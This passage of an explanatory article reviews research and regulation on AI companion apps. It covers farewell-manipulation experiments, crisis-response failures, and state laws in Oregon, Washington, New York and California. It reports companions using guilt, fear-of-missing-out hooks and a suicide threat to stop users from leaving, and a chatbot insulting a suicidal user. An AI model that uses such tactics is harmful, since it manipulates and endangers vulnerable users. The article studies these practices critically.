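In this last study, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. They read a single goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then answered questions on 100-point scales. Intent to quit the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. Intent to criticise the app to others averaged 35 after a neutral reply, 67 after restraint and 62 after emotional neglect. Pressure to respond had smaller effects on both, and premature exit had no significant effect on either.

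FOMO hooks caused no measurable backlash. Intent to quit was 43, slightly lower than after the neutral reply, and negative word of mouth was the same. The tactic that kept people longest therefore also seemed to harm the company least. De Freitas and his co-authors warn that this makes the tactic tempting for firms and a problem for regulators.

De Freitas said on Karpas's podcast that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation by FOMO, but the data don't quite support this. Participants rated all five tactics, including the FOMO hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They apparently noticed some manipulation but did not mind it enough to want to quit. Some may have judged the FOMO hook harmless because friends also say things like "I want to say one more thing."

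The results on legal blame are harder to interpret. The team had planned to combine two questions, whether the company was liable and whether it deserved to be sued, but the answers barely matched. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 58 even when the chatbot had replied only "Okay. That's all for now", so the question may have measured general distrust of such companies. The question about suing gave clearer results, with averages of 17 for the neutral reply, 31 for emotional neglect and 37 for restraint. All these figures are reactions to an imagined app, and people who have spent a year with a companion may be more forgiving or more hurt.

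### Coverage and later presentations

Press reports repeated the paper's overstatements. Tangermann, in *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, described "1,200 real farewells" and wrote that the apps use the tactics to stop users from leaving, which implies an intention that the audit could not establish. He also gave the rate as 43 percent. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, because the version that reports 37.4 percent still refers to "nearly half" of replies in its discussion section. The Harvard Gazette wrote that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14-fold, but this is true only of the number of messages, while time in the chat was about six times as long.

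Karpas correctly reported that fear-of-missing-out (FOMO) hooks worked best and that people stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. But in her edited interview, De Freitas appears to treat "fear of missing out" and "premature exit" as the same tactic. In the experiment, the FOMO hook drew almost four times as many messages as premature exit.

The abstract for De Freitas's 2026 talks, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent. If so, teaching users to recognise the FOMO hook could weaken it. The abstract otherwise repeats the main findings and gives the audit's rate as "over one-third".

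### Goodbyes in longer relationships

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), an independent team at Trinity College Dublin, later studied how companions react when a user plans to leave for good. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, they tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by hand in November 2025, saying they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. In most of the apps, the character expressed sadness or asked the user to explain the decision. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!"

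This fits the Harvard audit but does not replicate it. Rauh and colleagues point out that these were single messages, which can't show how often the apps send them, and that deleting an app is more drastic than logging off for the night. Replika was the only app in both audits. The team also found that whenever a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters. A study of goodbyes would miss this tactic, which also reaches users who leave without saying anything. Across the five apps, the team counted 276 dark patterns. The most common theme was money, including unclear prices and oversized "subscribe" buttons.

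Evidence about people with long relationships comes mainly from interviews. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a jealous Character.ai companion, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

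Another user had created that companion, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. The threat may have come from the character's description rather than from a plan to retain customers, though the company still ran the model that sent it. Companions do not always pressure users to stay. One told its user to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear all about it that night.

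The Harvard experiments included only adults, but teenagers may be particularly susceptible. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user whose character acts upset when the user mentions going away. The researchers write that such reactions can make an offline relationship feel like a betrayal of the chatbot.

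In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas attributes clingy farewells to companions' apparent need for care. He argues that leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need the user. He calls this "caregiving-system capture".

De Freitas's own experiment offers little support for the idea that appeals to users' urge to care keep them from leaving. Emotional neglect, the tactic that makes this appeal most directly, kept people for the shortest time of the five, and guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on users who are more attached, but his participants had known their companion, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker's interviews fit this prediction. One woman's companion kept doubting her love, so she repeatedly swore that she loved it, and others felt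 obliged to look after theirs. But the study had only 16 volunteers, too few to establish how common such feelings are, and it didn't compare attached users with new ones. To test the prediction, researchers would have to vary how attached people become and then send them the same farewell.

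## Crisis messages, wellness apps and the case for regulation

Some users tell an AI companion that they want to hurt or kill themselves. In *Chatbots and Mental Health* (*Journal of Consumer Psychology*, 2024), De Freitas, Stefano Puntoni and two other colleagues examined how often this happens and how the apps reply.

### How companion apps answered people in crisis

Around 3 to 5 percent of user interactions contained explicit mental health content, according to *Why AI-based wellness apps may not be safe*, a summary by EAPA, a British workplace counselling association. A significant proportion of these concerned urgent problems such as suicide or self-harm. On apps with millions of users, even this small share of interactions involves many people.

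The researchers also sent the apps test messages expressing different kinds of crisis. In Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas recalled that at least one app screened for the word "suicide" and answered it with a mental health resource. The apps were not prepared for other wordings, such as "I want to cut myself". A keyword filter catches only the words on its list, so other messages go to the language model, which may stay in character. EAPA quotes one chatbot's reply to a user with suicidal thoughts: "don't u coward".

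De Freitas and his co-authors later wrote that such failures expose companies to lawsuits and damage their brands. He told the Harvard Gazette that companies often give their safeguards little thought until "something really bad happens".

These results describe the apps of that time, and newer evidence is mixed. Scholich (2025) compared general-purpose chatbots with therapists and found that the chatbots validated and reassured users well, but gave directive advice without asking enough questions first. Scholich concluded that they were unsuitable for crises. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rated Wysa, a mental health app with 6 million users, an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Testers posing as 13-year-olds got it to play adult sexual games and celebrate eating disorder behaviour.

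MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports a far better result. Only 3 of 800 conversations were potentially high-risk and got past the safeguards. The studies tested different products in different ways, so they can't show whether chatbots in general have improved, but they suggest that safeguards now vary widely in quality between products.

### The gap between wellness apps and medical devices

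De Freitas and I. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* (2024) that American health regulators will never review most of these apps, although some people use them to seek help in a crisis.

The gap exists because US law classifies a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. A company that sells an app as a treatment for depression has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that says its app "may help reduce stress" usually doesn't, because wellness apps offer emotional support without claiming to treat illness. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that this distinction predates AI that people can use for much more than its maker advertises. Someone may treat a companion as a therapist even though no regulator has checked it and its maker may be optimising it for engagement. On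 Character.ai, users can pick a character labelled "therapist" or "psychiatrist". Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five of the most popular of these characters.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance keeps a hands-off approach to general wellness products, according to the American Medical Association's *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that an FDA advisory committee has been considering how to oversee generative AI tools for mental health.

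In February 2025, De Freitas and Cohen published a follow-up paper in *NEJM AI* on disclosure, humanlike design and vulnerable contexts. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2025), published later that year, describes two harms that come from a user's relationship with an app. One is what psychologists call ambiguous loss, which is grief without a clear ending, as when an update leaves a companion available but seemingly changed. The other is dysfunctional dependence, in which people keep using an app even though it harms their mental health. De Freitas compares this to staying in an abusive relationship.

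Across these papers and the Gazette interview, the two propose several remedies:

- **Edge cases:** companies should look for rare but dangerous situations, test how their app handles them, and disclose the results and what they have done about them. Regulators might eventually require this.
- **A new category:** regulators should treat these apps as "generative AI with health uses" instead of as medical devices.
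- **Warnings:** an app should state in simple language that it feels no care or concern for the user and can't provide therapy.
- **Crisis support:** an app should link to professional help and switch to clinically validated exercises when it detects a crisis.
- **Updates:** companies should plan for the distress that updates can cause, try them first on less invested users, such as those on the free version, and support communities where users can share their experiences.
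- **Humanlike design:** companies should have to show that the benefits of making a chatbot seem human outweigh the risks.

Testing for edge cases has the best support. In the crisis study, simply sending messages that a distressed person might plausibly write revealed serious failures, and any company could have done the same before launch. The case for warnings looks weaker. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond emotionally.

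If people grieve after an update because they were attached to the old companion, the advised trial on users with little attachment will miss the harm it is supposed to detect. The proposal on humanlike design conflicts with De Freitas's own loneliness experiments, in which a caring manner produced most of the relief. A company could cite those experiments to justify almost any amount of warmth.

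Participants in *Managing vulnerability*, a 2026 study of AI use among young adults with chronic conditions, went further and urged that the apps be classified as medical devices. That could backfire. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* points out that tools designed for psychological support already face the highest regulatory barriers, while millions of people confide in general-purpose chatbots. De Freitas and Cohen's category would avoid this problem by covering apps based on how people use them, though someone would still have to decide how much health-related use qualifies an app. De Freitas also has a financial interest in such rules through his stake in Flourish.

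### Why customers may not punish manipulation

De Freitas's case for limiting manipulative design is based on consumer psychology. Companies normally have a reason to drop tactics that customers hate, but the FOMO hook, the most effective one in his farewell experiments, caused no measurable backlash. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would therefore keep it.

In his August 2026 interview with Karpas for Tech Policy Press, De Freitas said that as long as an app has the incentive, "the app will be the one that decides", unless consumers notice the manipulation and leave. He suggested that regulators define which "imperceptible tactics" are acceptable.

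De Freitas's participants noticed the FOMO hook but tolerated it, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for it. The argument still works, but a regulator needs a better reason to step in, since people tolerate plenty of mild sales tricks. The best reason in his data is that the hook kept people chatting longer without making the chat more enjoyable.

De Freitas and his co-authors say that the farewell tactics fit existing legal definitions of dark patterns. They quote a 2022 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which describes dark patterns as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". A reply that ignores a goodbye or refuses permission to leave fits that description well. But the report isn't law, and to act against a company the FTC has to show that a practice is deceptive, or that it is unfair because it causes substantial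 injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Anyone can avoid a FOMO hook by closing the app, and the hook took up less than a minute and a half of participants' time on average. Deception may be easier to prove, for example if a companion claims to have a selfie to show when no picture exists.

The EU's AI Act is harder to apply than De Freitas and his co-authors suggest. They cite its wording on "subliminal" techniques, but users can plainly see a farewell message. The same article also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which fits these messages better. Even then, the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely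 to cause significant harm.

The experiments are good evidence that the replies changed what people did, but weaker evidence that the replies impaired anyone's judgment. The experiments did not measure lasting harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if a companion pressured a suicidal user to stay, or if repeated farewells deepened someone's dependence over months. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but this ban also requires significant harm.

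In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 US states and territories wrote to AI companies, including the makers of Replika, Chai and Character.ai. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), their letter listed both "manipulating users to increase retention" and anthropomorphization among dark patterns. Including anthropomorphization would mean that nearly every companion app uses a dark pattern.

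### What state laws require

State laws on AI companions contain disclosure rules, which tell users what they are dealing with, and design rules, which limit what the chatbot may do. The first laws relied mainly on disclosure and crisis protocols. New York's companion law, part of the state's 2025 budget legislation, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions*, reported that several industry groups had supported SB 243 over AB 1064, a stricter bill on minors' access. The governor did not sign AB 1064, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*.

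In March 2026 Washington and Oregon added rules on how AI companions may keep users engaged. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), California's law has no comparable restrictions on manipulative engagement.

| Law | Disclosure | Crisis messages | Keeping users in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Reminder every three hours that the companion is not human | Detection and referral | No rule |
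| California SB 243 | Notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; break reminders for known minors | Published protocol and referral | No rule |
| Washington HB 2225, in force January 2027 | Notice that the chatbot is not human, repeated every three hours | Published protocol and referral | Ban on manipulative engagement of minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Notice if users could mistake the companion for a person; break reminders for minors | Published protocol, referral and further help if the danger continues | Ban on guilt and distress messages to minors who want to leave, and on rewards meant to prolong use |

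Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers behavior that closely resembles what the farewell study describes. When a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete their account, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from sending unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment". It must also prevent other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy.

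Oregon's ban clearly covers emotional neglect, and probably the more reproachful versions of premature exit. It doesn't clearly cover the FOMO hook, which appeals to curiosity. Oregon has therefore banned a tactic that companies already had some reason to avoid, because it puts users off, and left the most effective one alone. The ban may still be worthwhile, because guilt could hurt teenagers in ways that aren't measured by how long they stay in the chat.

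Washington may be better able to act against the hook. The House version of its bill, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), has a nearly identical clause about goodbyes. But it also has a general ban on manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and its eight examples include statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". A lawyer could argue that "before you go, I want to say one more thing" falls under that ban.

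Both states' engagement rules protect only minors, presumably because it is easier to win support for protecting children than for restricting adults' choices. De Freitas has no experimental data on minors.

Two larger states considered broader rules in 2026. New York's legislature passed *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from offering minors a companion that makes emotional appeals, flatters them or claims a personal relationship with them. Penalties would run up to $25,000 per violation. In July the technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill. In California, AB 2023 would have barred any design likely to interfere with a reasonable child's autonomy or choice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis. That wording is broad enough to cover a FOMO hook. A related bill, SB 1119, passed the State Assembly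 on August 31 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

There is no clear evidence that lawmakers drew on De Freitas's work. Neither Oregon's law nor the House version of Washington's bill mentions it, and their similar wording on goodbyes suggests a shared template. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature warned about chatbots that message inactive users with "I miss you", a tactic for bringing people back rather than stopping them from leaving. The sponsor of the New York bill credited the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, and mentioned current research only in general terms.

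### Vagueness, free speech and lost benefits

Much of the criticism of these laws concerns their definitions. Oregon's definition of a companion depends partly on whether the system asks unprompted questions about "emotional topics". JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* asks whether applying for a loan or shopping for clothes would count. Because users can sue for $1,000 per violation, a company may face a costly case over this question even if it eventually wins. IAPP's *A view from DC* predicts that Washington's law will cover ordinary company chatbots as they become more conversational.

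This is a fair criticism of the definitions, but much less so of the farewell rules. A goodbye is easy to identify, and De Freitas's team sorted the replies into six tactics. A rule could ban those tactics by name, including the FOMO hook, but a company could then switch to one not on the list. A general standard, such as the one in AB 2023, would cover new tactics but leave companies less certain about what they may do.

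Free speech is a harder problem. Government Technology reported that First Amendment advocates opposed even SB 243, which is mostly about disclosure. American courts generally accept requirements to state plain facts about a product more readily than bans on particular messages, and Oregon's rule depends on the emotional content of what a chatbot writes. Defenders can reply that a scripted plea from software is a sales technique and that the state has more freedom to protect children. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.ai's output was protected speech, but the ruling came early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and did not settle the larger question of whether chatbot output is protected.

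The last objection is that regulation could take away something that helps people. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) warns that states may restrict companions before the technology reaches its potential. CCIA argues that a 16-year-old and a 7-year-old use the internet too differently for one set of rules, and wants New York's bill to cover only children under 13. That would leave out teenagers, and 72 percent of the 13- to 17-year-olds in a survey cited by Government Technology had tried an AI companion.

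De Freitas's research supports the objection to some rules but undermines it for others. Users should lose very little if manipulative farewells are banned, since even the FOMO hook added nothing to their enjoyment. New York's bill would take away much more, because a companion that can't express feelings or claim any relationship with a teenager would lose much of the warmth that made De Freitas's participants less lonely.
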